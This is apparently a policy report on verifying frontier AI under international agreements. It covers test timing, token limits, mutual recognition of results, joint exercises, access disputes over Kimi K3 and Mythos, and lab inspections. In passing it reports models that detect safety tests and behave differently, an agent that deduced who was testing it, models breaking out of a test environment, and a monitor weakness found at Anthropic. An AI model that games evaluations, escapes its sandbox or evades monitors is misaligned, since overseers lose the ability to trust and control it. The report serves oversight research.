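Testers can save more time by repeating only the tests whose results a change might affect. If a developer replaces a safety filter and leaves the model alone, testers can test the new filter and keep the old results on the model's knowledge. This works less well for a newly trained model. AISI's *More compute, more capability* found that newer models do worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the test suite, even as their average scores rise. A developer may not know everything that has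 changed, so testers should also run a random sample of the tests the developer considers unnecessary.

Screening reserves deep tests for models that show warning signs in quick ones. This suits a busy institute, but experts never examine a model that wrongly passes the screen. According to AISI, how well a light test can substitute for a deeper one is an open scientific question. Until testers know, they could run deep tests on a few models that passed the screen and count how many should have failed.

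Finally, testers can start earlier by using an unfinished version of the model. AISI has considered doing most of its testing on such "proxy" models. However, further training may give the final model new abilities or weaken its safeguards. Charnock and colleagues note that a model can change significantly even during a 20-business-day window. The US prefers near-final versions, which reduces this problem but leaves less extra time for testing.

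A 30-day test could combine these methods. Testers would prepare their tasks, human comparisons and draft report before the 30 days began. They could use the first ten days for automated tests on a near-final version and the next two weeks for expert work on the most worrying results. In the last six days, they would repeat some of the tests on the final version, check the results and report their findings. If the final version behaved differently, they would need more time, and the rules should guarantee it in advance.

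### What rushed tests get wrong

A low computing limit can make a capable model look safe. AISI reported in July 2026 that raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens per task changed its estimate of the length of hacking task the best models can complete 80% of the time from roughly two hours to 14. METR's similar measure uses a 50% success rate. If a treaty required extra safeguards at eight hours, the same model would fall well below the threshold when tested with the lower token limit and well above it with the higher one.

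Testing with a low token limit underestimates models mainly on long tasks, because an agent needs more tokens for work that would take a person longer. No model AISI tested completed "The Last Ones", a simulated attack that would take an expert about 20 hours, with a limit of fewer than 30 million tokens. Newer models also gain more from a higher limit than older ones, so tests with the low limit underestimated how fast models were improving. For models released over the previous year, the trend was about 60% steeper with the higher limit.

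A higher token limit doesn't always raise a model's score. On HealthBench, a medical test, AISI found that models stopped improving within the usual limit, perhaps because they couldn't check their answers as they can when running code. Testers could therefore raise the limit until the score levels off, and report the score at each limit. If they run out of time while the score is still rising, they should report the last score as a minimum. A treaty that sets a score threshold should also state the token limit.

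Hurried testers are also more likely to reuse tests that are now too easy to show differences between strong models, a problem METR (2026) expects for many benchmarks based on human abilities. AISI's attack simulations are becoming too easy in this way. GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete one from start to finish. Writing a harder simulation and timing human experts on it could easily take longer than the access window, so testers need to have the harder version ready before models master the current one.

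More time on the same tests won't help if the model can detect that it is being tested. OpenAI has found that its newer models often can, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026). Such a model might behave well for testers and differently for customers. Small inconsistencies in a test environment can reveal its purpose. In April 2026, AISI described an AI agent that, from inside a closed test environment, identified the organisation running it, inferred the identity of a human operator and reconstructed some of AISI's recent research activity.

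Testers can make their environments more realistic and compare a model's behaviour in tests with its behaviour in ordinary use, though the comparison requires records from the developer. Neither method gives certainty. Test awareness weakens evidence of how a model chooses to behave more than evidence of what it can do. A model that breaks into a well-secured practice network without cheating has the skill to do so, whether or not it knew the network was fake, but one that behaves honestly in a test may not do so elsewhere.

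### Can testing ever catch up?

There is a good case that international verification can't keep pace with frontier AI releases. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) explains that tests can establish a lower limit on a model's ability but not an upper limit, since someone else might succeed where the testers failed by using better prompts, better tools or more computing power. Testers can't try everything that millions of users will, however long they have before release.

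Testing is also becoming more work. If the length of the tasks that models can complete keeps growing tenfold a year, AISI's data suggest that the hardest tasks will need five to ten times as many tokens each year. Cheaper and faster computing may offset much of that, but the human experts whose results are used for comparison don't get faster. Some dangers also now appear before testers arrive. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) acknowledges that progress has outpaced several methods for managing risk, and that risks are emerging during development itself, as they did when OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment in July.

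A verifier rarely needs to know everything a model can do. An agreement can limit testing to a narrower question, such as whether a model can complete a particular kind of cyberattack with a stated amount of computing power. One confirmed success is enough to require stronger safeguards, so testers can sometimes finish early. They can also write the test months before the model exists. The improvements that make models harder to test can also make AI better at helping testers search records, attack safeguards and write new tasks, although the testers would have to check its work.

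This reply is convincing for specific abilities but not for general safety. AISI said in 2024 that the science was too immature for testers to certify a model as safe, and its later findings on computing limits and cheating give little reason to change that view. Governments could reasonably expect a 30-day test to catch many known dangers, but they should not treat a pass as proof that a model has no other dangers.

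An agreement therefore has to state what happens when a test is inconclusive. The developer of a closed model could begin with a limited release while testing continues, then expand access as the evidence improves. An open-weight release can't be expanded in stages or reversed, so the developer should have to wait for a clear result, even if that takes longer than 30 days.

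## Accepting another country's test results

Many governments will want to know whether a new model is dangerous, but few have an institute that can find out, and every extra team with access gives thieves another way to steal the model. Under mutual recognition, one country accepts another's tests or certificates without repeating them. Governments have such arrangements for chemicals, radio equipment and medicines, but not yet for frontier AI.

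### Competence, data and decisions

Suppose AISI finds that a new model completes a simulated attack on a company network in six of ten attempts. The British government then decides that the developer's safeguards are strong enough for the model to go on sale.

Japan could accept AISI's competence, meaning it agrees AISI knows how to run such tests. That alone would save no time, because Japan could still insist on its own test. If Japan accepted AISI's data, it would take the six-out-of-ten result as given and judge the safeguards for itself. If it accepted Britain's decision, it would let the model go on sale without reviewing the evidence.

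Accepting another country's decisions is quickest, but it works only between countries that tolerate the same risks. A country whose hospitals run old software might reasonably refuse a model that Britain allows. Accepting only its test data is the better aim for AI, because each government still makes its own decision and avoids most of the work, since a test takes weeks and reading a report takes days.

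### Chemicals, radios and medicines

The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, runs the best-known system for accepting other countries' test data. Before selling a new pesticide or industrial chemical, a company has to show regulators how toxic the chemical is, often by testing it on animals. Since May 1981, OECD members have had to accept safety data from one another's laboratories if the laboratory followed the OECD's test guidelines and its principles of good laboratory practice. The guidelines describe how to run each test, while the principles cover matters such as record-keeping and quality checks. Each government still decides whether to allow the chemical.

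An expert group began drafting the laboratory principles in 1978, so the system took about three years to set up. Members did not commit to a common approach to inspecting the laboratories until 1989. Under that approach, a government that doubts a study can ask the laboratory's home country to audit it. The OECD estimated in 2019 that its chemical-safety programme, mainly through this system, saved governments and companies more than €309 million a year.

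The United States and the EU tried a broader arrangement for manufactured products. Talks began in 1994, and the agreement took effect in December 1998. It lets approved laboratories on each side certify that radios meet the other's rules. Manufacturers can therefore get both certificates at home, although neither side changed its rules. After a two-year transition, the part covering radios was working by the end of 2000, more than six years after the talks began.

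Other parts of the agreement went badly. The two sides could not settle how the US workplace-safety agency would approve European laboratories, and the EU suspended the part on electrical safety in 2003. The part on medicines was meant to let each side rely on the other's factory inspections, but it had little effect until the two sides rewrote it in 2017. American regulators then had to finish assessing every EU country's inspectorate, which they did for human medicines in July 2019, 21 years after the two sides signed the original agreement.

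If AI institutes needed the three years that the chemicals system took, one developer would release about 17 flagship models in that time. The institutes could probably move faster, because there are only about ten to assess and many of their staff already work together. The chemicals system can recognise particular tests because a method for testing toxicity stays useful for decades. AI tests become outdated sooner, so an AI agreement would have to recognise institutes and procedures instead.

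### What an AI arrangement would need

Governments would first need shared methods, such as the core standard and test register described earlier. Each report would also have to identify the exact model version. A cryptographic hash of the model's parameters would let a second institute confirm that it had received the same model, although the hash would not cover safety filters that run separately.

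Governments would then need evidence that each institute applies the methods properly. Reviewers from two other institutes could watch a live test, read the logs and mark a sample of answers without seeing the original marks. They could also give every institute the same open-weight model and compare the scores. A two-week review of each of ten institutes would take 20 weeks with one review team and ten weeks with two, a small fraction of the time the drug regulators needed.

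Institutes also need a protected way to exchange results, because some details, such as a working method for getting past a model's safeguards, would help criminals. The Canadian AI Safety Institute has proposed "selective disclosure", according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). Testers would publish the purpose and method of a test but withhold sensitive data about weapons or hacking. Partner institutes would need to see more than the public does, or mutual recognition would mean accepting conclusions they could not check.

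Finally, each country would need the right to retest, and there would need to be an agreed rule for when two results conflict. Suppose a model's true success rate on a simulated attack is 45%, and two institutes each make ten attempts. Their results will differ by three or more successes about a quarter of the time by chance. With 40 attempts each, a gap at least as large in percentage terms (30 points) would arise by chance only about 1% of the time. Without an agreed margin, a government that wanted to reject a result could keep retesting until it got a different one.

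### One model and six countries

Suppose six countries each need a 20-day test of the same model. The table compares five ways of organising the work. For the last two rows, also suppose that each country not running a test spends three days reviewing the results.

| Arrangement | Days until all six countries have a result | Total days of work across all institutes |
|---|---|---|
| Six tests in sequence | 120 | 120 |
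| Six tests in parallel | 20 | 120 |
| One test, no review | 20 | 20 |
| One test, five reviews | 23 | 35 |
| Two tests in parallel, four reviews | 23 | 52 |

Having countries test a model one after another is too slow. With a new flagship every 65 days, only three of the six countries would finish before the developer replaced it.

Mutual recognition mainly saves labour, since one country testing a model is no faster than six testing it in parallel. Few institutes could keep up if every country tested every model. If three developers each released a flagship every 65 days, each country would have about 337 days of testing a year. If the six countries divided the tests equally and reviewed one another's results, each would have about 98 days of work. A developer would also have to support only one outside team per model instead of six.

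If only one institute tests a model, nobody catches the institute's mistakes. If an institute has a 20% chance of missing a dangerous ability, two institutes working independently would both miss it only 4% of the time. A third would cut the figure to 0.8%, and three more would add very little. Real tests are less independent, since institutes that share methods also share blind spots. Even so, two tests and four reviews look like the best compromise. Each country would have about 146 days of work a year, less than half what it would have if every country tested every model.

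### Three joint exercises

The International Network has done the most to find out whether institutes in different countries get comparable results. It has run three joint testing exercises. This section describes them using participants' accounts, including UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* and the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025).

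| Exercise | Models | Subject | Who took part |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Meta's Llama 3.1 405B | General knowledge, invented facts and performance in several languages | The US, UK and Singapore led |
| February 2025 | Two open-weight models | Whether models follow safety rules in ten languages | Singapore, Japan and the UK led, with Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Kenya and South Korea |
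| July 2025 | Two as agents, two as judges of those agents, and two in hacking tests | Leaks of sensitive information and fraud, in nine languages; hacking | Singapore led on leaks and fraud and the UK on hacking, with the same six partners and Japan |

The Network published the exercises about three and five months apart, which roughly indicates how long each one took. At that pace, one or two newer flagship models would often come out before an exercise finished. The United States, home to most of the leading developers, is not listed as a participant in the last two exercises.

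The July exercise shows that making results comparable takes a lot of work. For the tests on leaks and fraud, Singapore's team started with about 1,500 tasks and 1,200 simulated software tools. France and Kenya added some of them. Six countries translated the material and marked the results in their own languages. Translation raised questions that don't come up with ordinary chatbots, such as whether to translate the name of a tool that an agent has to call.

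The participants also had AI models judge whether the agents had behaved safely, then compared those judgements with human ones. One model disagreed with people in about 23% of cases and the other in about 28%. In most languages the models were more lenient than people because they missed inconsistencies that people noticed. Disagreement on that scale could reverse a decision. If humans would pass an agent on 40% of tasks, a model that disagreed with them on 23% could report a pass rate anywhere from 17% to 63%.

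For the hacking tests, the UK, Australia and the EU's AI Office first ran two public benchmarks with the same settings, then each changed different settings. One model became less accurate as testers raised its "temperature", which controls how random its answers are, while the other hardly changed. Software faults in the test environment affected between 13% and 40% of the tasks the models failed. An institute that accepted those scores without reading the test records could have concluded that a model was weak when the test was faulty.

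The testers also found that doubling the limit from 2.5 million tokens to 5 million produced almost no extra successes. They warned that this might not hold for stronger models, and a year later AISI found that it didn't. If countries had written the 2.5 million limit into a recognition agreement in 2025, they would have accepted test results from one another in 2026 that underestimated what models could do.

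These exercises were not meant to approve a model for release. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025) says the July exercise aimed to improve methods, not to rank models. The participants kept the models anonymous, so outsiders can't repeat the tests on them. The results show that institutes can divide up a large test and find the reasons for their disagreements. It is still unknown whether they could do so in 20 days, with a secret model and a company waiting to release it.

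### From exercises to agreed principles

The Network narrowed its focus to the science of measuring and evaluating AI when it took its new name in December 2025. Members met in San Diego that month, and UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* lists eight areas of agreement. Testers should decide what an evaluation is for before running it, and publish enough about their methods for others to repeat it. They should choose settings that match the purpose, either to draw out a model's best performance or to imitate ordinary use. They should check the quality of results, report uncertainty, and consider different languages and cultures. They should also describe each evaluation separately and explain the main findings in plain language.

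The members left five questions open:

- whether an evaluation needs a theory of how the measured ability could cause harm
- what to prioritise when time and money are short
- which information to share and which to keep secret
- how much freedom a standard report template should allow
- how to test a whole AI system, including its tools and filters, instead of the model alone

The questions about secrecy and report templates matter most for mutual recognition, because a government can't rely on a foreign score without knowing how the testers got it.

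In July 2026 the Network met in Seoul and completed its first best-practice document. The guidance covers how to choose benchmarks, keep evaluations comparable, draw out a model's abilities and record what happened. The Canadian proposal on disclosure was one of three papers on the open questions. In the other two, France's institute recommended starting with light tests and asking which results would change a decision, and Singapore's institute described how to test complete systems. The Network's next tasks include guidance on AI agents, the systems that cause the most concern.

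The Network took 20 months from its launch to produce this document, long enough for a developer to release about nine flagship models. The document's principles would make foreign results easier to trust, but none of them commits a member to accept one. The members that are ready could make that commitment in a short agreement covering one type of test, such as simulated network attacks, without waiting for all ten to join.

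### Seven days to test Kimi K3

The United States and Britain have gone further by testing models together. UK AISI announced an agreement on joint testing and shared access with its American counterpart on 2 April 2024. The two institutes published the results of their first joint pre-release test, of an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on 19 November, 231 days after the announcement and 28 days after Anthropic released the model. They published their results for OpenAI's o1 in December, 13 days after its release.

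The institutes were faster still in July 2026. The Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3 through its own servers on 16 July and planned to publish the model's parameters by 27 July. Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) described alarm in Washington at a model that might rival the best American systems. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) came out on 23 July, seven days after the release. Governments and companies therefore had a result four days before the model was due to be available for download.

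The institutes used two main tests. One of them, ExploitBench, contains 41 tasks based on real flaws in the software that runs code inside the Chrome browser, and measures how far a model gets towards taking control of a computer. Kimi K3 scored 32%, and GLM-5.2, previously the open-weight model with the strongest hacking skills, scored 24%. But Kimi K3 never achieved full control, while the strongest models did so on an average of 20 of the 41 tasks.

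The other test was The Last Ones, AISI's simulated attack on a company network. With a limit of 100 million tokens, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the most capable American models. Kimi K3 finished the attack in one of ten attempts. The institutes concluded that it could attack small, weakly defended networks on its own if someone gave it initial access. Its safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this.

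Assessing the model quickly meant testing it less thoroughly. Because of how Moonshot hosted the model, the institutes could run only some of their tests. They estimated Kimi K3's overall hacking ability from ExploitBench alone, with a wider margin of error than for other models. The assessment also left out biology and chemistry. It was enough to answer an urgent question about one danger, but not to decide whether the model was safe in general.

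Releasing test results can take longer than the testing itself. A former State Department official writes in Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict* that CAISI tested the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 within a week of its release, but that the Commerce Department then held the results for months. A recognition agreement should therefore set a deadline for sharing results with partners, whether or not a government publishes them.

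The Kimi K3 assessment was also an easier case than mutual recognition. Both institutes took part, so neither had to rely on work it had not seen, and both governments wanted the results.

### Who got to test Mythos

Anthropic's Mythos models strained the current arrangements further, because the models were highly capable at hacking, and both the developer and three sets of authorities were involved. Access varied widely from one release to the next.

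| Model | Tester | Access |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | AISI | Before release, April 2026 |
| Mythos 5 | ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency | About three months after release |
| Mythos 5.1 | AISI | None before release |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | AISI | Before release |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | ENISA | Within about a week of release |
| Mythos 5.2 | AISI | Before release |

UK AISI had early access at first, and tested pre-release versions of Mythos Preview for signs that it would sabotage safety research. In AISI's hacking tests in April, Mythos Preview became the first model to finish a simulated attack called The Last Ones, succeeding in three of ten attempts. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reported that AISI tested a newer version in May, which succeeded in six of ten. Chance could explain that difference, but the newer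 version also completed a second simulated attack, Cooling Tower, that no model had finished before. A country that had accepted the April result would have been relying on outdated evidence within about a month, for a model still sold under the same name.

The EU waited much longer, as The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra* recounts. In May, 30 members of the European Parliament wrote to the European Commission asking for ENISA to get access. A parliamentary committee invited Anthropic to a public hearing, but the company declined, citing short notice. In June, Anthropic agreed in principle to give ENISA access. From 2 August, the Commission could enforce the AI Act's duties on the developers of the most powerful models, and it said it would seek access if necessary.

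The Commission confirmed in September that ENISA was testing Mythos 5. Anthropic had released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September, so the agency was starting on a model that its developer had replaced. The Commission has not said whether political pressure or its new legal powers led to the agreement. Neither side has said which configuration ENISA received. OpenAI's quicker handover of GPT-6 Astra suggests that the five-month wait was not inevitable.

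Mutual recognition could have given the EU part of what it wanted in April, because AISI had already measured the model's hacking skills. European governments can learn from a test report that a model finds software flaws, but they need access to the model to look for flaws in their own systems.

The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* cites a Financial Times report that Britain's AISI did not get Mythos 5.1 before its release, the first time a developer had withheld a major model from the institute. British officials reportedly feared that American companies were becoming protectionist. In public, however, a Cabinet Office spokesperson said that AISI still worked closely with Anthropic and had tested GPT-6 Astra before its release the previous week, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing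 body*.

Anthropic did not explain the decision directly. It said in its launch announcement that Mythos 5.1 was available only to a set of American organisations, and that it was working with the US government to add domestic and international partners as quickly as possible. Anthropic describes Mythos 5.1 as the same model as Fable 5.1 with looser safeguards for biology and cybersecurity. AISI could use Fable 5.1 like any other customer, but the model's stronger safeguards would have made its underlying hacking ability hard to measure.

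On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI until the US government had tested them. A senior official said the aim was to secure American systems before partners received the models (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). The official said this was the policy for every new frontier model, "because they're American companies". A British official confirmed the request, which reportedly covered Claude Opus 5.5 and two new GPT-6 models (Kelly, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models from UK's AI Security*).

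The request made testing sequential instead of parallel. If the United States used the full 30 days its framework allows and Britain then needed 20, the two tests would take 50 days of a 65-day release interval, compared with 30 days if they ran at the same time.

On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had dropped the request, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) notes that AISI later tested a version of Mythos 5.2 before the model's release on 9 November. The gap in British access was short, but it covered several releases. Britain had no agreement that entitled it to the models or to the American results, so another change of policy could cut off access just as quickly.

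### Secrecy and national interest

The US government has security reasons for testing Mythos before its allies do. A version with few safeguards is a powerful hacking tool, and each foreign institute that holds it is another target for spies. If American testers find that it can break into a widely used program, officials will want time to repair their own systems. But allies run much of the same software, so a long delay leaves them exposed to a danger that US officials already know about.

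Some analysts expect American reluctance to last. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a think tank, argues that Washington increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset. Washington could then see a network of foreign institutes that depends on early access to American models as an attempt to govern American technology from abroad. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, called the withholding of Mythos 5.1 a "worrying precedent", noting that AISI has more overall capacity than CAISI. The United States may be giving up useful help with its own testing to keep control.

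Letting partners rely on American test results would be less intrusive than giving them the models, but American secrecy makes relying on the results difficult too. Fortune (2026) reported in August that the White House did not plan to publish its testing framework. Gizmodo had earlier described doubts about whether CAISI could still share its findings with the public. An ally might accept an unexplained American warning because ignoring it would be risky, but it would have less reason to accept an unexplained pass for an American company's product.

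A government may be lenient towards its own companies, while a rival government may exaggerate the danger of their models. Pairing an institute from the developer's home country with one from elsewhere would help with this conflict of interest, because neither could settle the result alone. If they disagreed, a third institute would retest the model.

The Mythos case also shows the risk of relying on a single institute. AISI still had its highest-risk hacking tests on hold after the July incident, so it could not have run them on Mythos 5.1 even if Anthropic had handed over the model before launch. Any country that depended entirely on British results would have had no results from those tests to accept.

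### China's absence from the Network

China is not a member of the Network, although its companies make most of the strongest open-weight models. Other countries can test those models once they are available, as the Kimi K3 assessment showed, but they have no arrangement for testing them earlier. China likewise has no means of checking American models before release.

Beijing also has reason to distrust Western results. The former State Department official who praised the Kimi K3 assessment wants US allies to run regular joint tests to provide evidence for restricting Chinese models. The official argues that shared results would make restrictions harder to dismiss as protectionism. That argument may persuade other allies, but it would make cooperating with the testers look to Moonshot or the Chinese government like helping to build a case against Chinese companies.

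The two countries could start by comparing their institutes' test results on the same open-weight model, so neither would have to reveal a secret one. Both institutes would run the same tasks with the same token limit and number of attempts, and hand over their results on the same day. If the scores agreed within a margin set in advance, each side would have some evidence that the other's institute was competent. At the Network's pace, the exercise would take three to five months. The US-China dialogue already covers methods for testing models, so it could host the work once China decides which institute should take part.

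Closed models would still be hard to verify. A third country that both sides trusted could test them and send the same report to Washington and Beijing. Singapore is a plausible candidate, since its institute led the Network's work on agents in nine languages, including Mandarin. But it would need early access to the most sensitive versions of American models, and in September the White House was unwilling to give even Britain that access until American testers had finished.

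## Inspecting laboratories and data centres

Testers can examine only the models a company gives them. Inspectors would have to enter the laboratories where researchers develop models and the data centres where the chips run to learn whether the company has other models or broke a limit while training one. Nuclear inspectors have done similar work for more than 50 years. They decide how often to visit by estimating how quickly a country could cheat.

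### How often to inspect

The IAEA starts from "conversion time", the time a country would need to turn nuclear material into metal parts for a bomb. It assumes the country has already built the facilities it needs and tested the bomb's other components. In its 2001 safeguards glossary, the IAEA set a target for how soon inspectors should detect the loss of each type of material.

| Material | Conversion time | Detection target |
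|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium metal | 7 to 10 days | 1 month |
| Unused compounds of the same materials | 1 to 3 weeks | 1 month |
| The same materials in used reactor fuel | 1 to 3 months | 3 months |
| Low-enriched or natural uranium, and thorium | 3 to 12 months | 1 year |

The targets are only a rough match. A country that took plutonium metal just after a monthly inspection could finish the parts about three weeks before the next one. The IAEA can also inspect less often in countries where it has found no sign of hidden material. Its 2022 glossary describes plans for individual countries that take into account each one's facilities, record-keeping and cooperation.

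The closest equivalent for AI is the time a developer would need to complete a forbidden training run. The next table uses the earlier example's assumption that each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second.

| Chips in the data centre | Time for a 10²⁵ FLOP run | Time for a 10²³ FLOP run |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 289 days | 2.9 days |
| 10,000 | 29 days | 7 hours |
| 100,000 | 2.9 days | 42 minutes |

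Monthly visits would be just frequent enough to catch a 10²⁵ FLOP run in progress at a data centre with 10,000 chips. With 100,000 chips, inspectors would have to visit every two or three days. Inspectors would have almost no chance of catching a 10²³ FLOP run, the size at which the draft superintelligence agreement bans further training of an existing model. They could find it afterwards in the records, but by then the company could have copied the model to another site. Large data centres therefore need continuous monitoring, by resident inspectors or equipment.

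### Short notice after long negotiations

Treaties that took years to negotiate can put inspectors on a site within hours or days.

| Type of inspection | Minimum notice | Yearly limit |
|---|---|---|
| Additional Protocol | 24 hours, or 2 hours if inspectors are already at the site | No fixed number |
| CWC, plants handling higher-risk chemicals (Schedule 2) | 48 hours | 2 per plant |
| CWC, lower-risk chemical plants | 120 hours | 2 per plant, and no more than 20 per country |
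| CWC, challenge inspection | 12 hours before inspectors reach the country | No fixed number |
| New START | 32 hours before inspectors reach the country | 18 by each side |

The Chemical Weapons Convention took 17 years to get from the first talks to the first inspection, but a plant may now have only two days to prepare for one. In a challenge inspection, any member can demand access to a suspicious site in another member's territory. The executive council has 12 hours to stop the inspection by a three-quarters majority. The host can negotiate the terms of access but must admit inspectors within 108 hours of their arrival in the country. The process can therefore take about five days, less than a tenth of the usual interval between flagship models.

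No member of the Chemical Weapons Convention requested a challenge inspection between 1997 and 2025. Accusing another government is politically risky, and an inspection that found nothing would embarrass the accuser. An AI agreement would do better to rely on routine inspections, which need no accusation.

An AI agreement would also need different rules about computers. During a challenge inspection, the host may cover sensitive equipment and log off its computer systems. That protects secrets at a chemical plant, but at an AI laboratory it would hide most of the evidence, which is on the computers. Notice of 32 hours, which is too short to hide a missile silo, would also give an employee ample time to delete training logs. The agreement could require companies to copy their logs continuously to storage they cannot alter.

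Quick access also depends on both sides continuing to allow it. The United States and Russia carried out 328 inspections under New START before pausing them in March 2020 because of the pandemic. The inspections never resumed, and the treaty expired in February 2026.

### Whole-lab inspection

In August 2026, two researchers at the Center for AI Safety, a US non-profit, proposed letting American inspectors work inside Chinese AI companies and Chinese inspectors inside American ones. *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (Choussat and Khoja, 2026) calls this whole-lab inspection. The inspectors could walk around offices and data centres, examine equipment and question employees about their work.

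Inspectors would also have read-only access to company messages, work logs, code and data on how the chips are being used. Choussat and Khoja compare this access to what a company's head of information security can see. They say companies could easily provide it because most already record employees' screens and keystrokes and save logs of their experiments.

If an agreement banned AI systems from carrying out AI research on their own, inspectors could list the computing jobs that used the most chips and ask what each was for. They could also check how long AI agents had worked unsupervised, how much computing power the company gave them, and whether any agent had started a training run. To verify a limit on post-training, inspectors could measure a model's abilities before and after, and check which skills the training material targeted. An agreement might allow training for medicine but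 not for general improvements in coding. A cap on training compute can't allow one and block the other, and a test before release comes too late to stop the training.

The proposal needs no new technology because it does not try to keep the work private. Choussat and Khoja accept that a determined government could defeat the privacy-preserving devices that will be available soon, for instance by extracting a chip's secret keys. They argue that people who can see the work directly don't need such devices.

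*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) partly supports them. It rates physical inspection as ready to use now, though it is labour-intensive and can't provide continuous monitoring. But it cites an assessment that the most demanding level of AI auditing is "not yet technically and organizationally feasible". That level includes taking hardware samples apart and continuously looking for deliberate deception. Inspectors could start work immediately, but they couldn't yet be confident of catching a government that had prepared for inspection.

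### Trade secrets, hidden sites and consent

One objection to inspections is that inspectors would learn how their rivals build models. Choussat and Khoja reply that these secrets already leak. Employees change jobs and publish research, companies share breakthroughs on internal message boards, and foreign governments can bribe staff or hack the company. They argue that if one country raced ahead, its rival would soon steal enough to catch up.

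That reply shows that secrecy is imperfect, but not that it is worthless. A spy gets fragments and may get caught, whereas an inspector could read everything and ask the researchers to explain it. The United States would also give up more than China, because American models are some months ahead. The United States couldn't take that knowledge back if the agreement collapsed.

The usual safeguards would help less than they do with private assessors. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) suggests giving assessors company-managed devices, screening what they take away and barring them from joining a competitor for a time. Some senior American bank examiners face a one-year ban of this kind, but it would offer little protection against a Chinese government inspector, who already works for the competitor. Countries could have the right to reject individual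 inspectors, as they can with IAEA inspectors, although they might use that right to cause delays.

Inspectors could also learn how to sabotage a company. Choussat and Khoja say that if either country refused or withdrew from inspections, the other could slow its AI development by secretly corrupting training data or attacking its chips. This threat would make it harder to get consent to inspections, because an inspector who had seen a company's internal systems would know where to attack.

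Whole-lab inspection would also miss a laboratory that nobody had declared. Choussat and Khoja would look for one by comparing chip makers' production and sales records with the chips at declared sites, then checking satellite images and electricity use. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests inspecting data centres for hidden rooms, but that wouldn't reveal training spread over many small sites. Inspectors could therefore be confident about what happened in the buildings they entered and still miss part of a country's AI programme.

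Getting governments to consent to inspections may be the hardest problem. Choussat and Khoja expect both governments to accept them if AI begins to cause mass unemployment or military crises, since those dangers would cross borders. They point out that Americans and Russians inspected each other's nuclear bases even in tense years. However, *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) observes that Soviet objections to inspections held up arms control for decades. It recommends inspecting only the largest groups of chips and protecting trade secrets. Such inspections would be easier to accept but would reveal much less about research.

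Governments would need laws to make companies admit foreign inspectors, and those laws could contain exceptions. When Congress put the Chemical Weapons Convention into American law, it let the president refuse any inspection that might threaten national security. A similar exception for AI could cover almost every leading laboratory.

### Visiting and resident inspectors

Rival governments have accepted resident inspectors before. The INF Treaty let the United States and the Soviet Union each station up to 30 inspectors at the gate of one of the other's missile factories, at Votkinsk in Russia and Magna in Utah. They checked what left the factory but had no right to study how it worked. Scher and Thiergart think governments could set up similar monitoring at data-centre gates in under two years, largely with existing fences and cameras, to make sure nobody secretly moves chips. This would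 protect more secrets than inspecting whole labs, but it wouldn't show what the chips were doing.

Visiting inspectors cost less than resident ones and have less time to become friendly with the people they are checking. Resident inspectors see how work changes from week to week and can follow up a suspicious answer the same day. Being there throughout matters in AI because some problems, such as OpenAI's Hugging Face incident, arise long before a model is finished, as Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out.

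Even short stays inside companies have been useful. In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks testing some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents. METR found that changing a single software setting would make the company misclassify agents' activity, so monitors would be much less likely to check it. METR said this would have been very hard to spot without detailed knowledge of Anthropic's systems. That summer, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face incident, but they couldn't question the model involved.

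Both companies have since agreed to longer arrangements. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, announced that the company had begun giving METR "employee-like access". *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026) reports that six METR staff received company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk teams. Anthropic compared them to the examiners that regulators place in large banks. A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four outside assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire.

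| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duration | Ongoing | 4 months | 6 weeks |
| Access | Close to that of Anthropic's own risk teams | Selected models, training data and monitoring records | A handful of models, plus selected tests and records |
| Publication | METR publishes its assessments and Anthropic has no veto | Two public reports | One public report, with no results on internal-only models |
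| Redactions | Narrow categories agreed in advance, such as customer data and model designs | Confidential information, but not findings that are merely unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |

All three assessors can say publicly when redactions affect their work. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes another restriction on Apollo Research, which can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. A similar rule in a treaty would let a government suppress much of what inspectors learned from interviews, which are one of their best tools.

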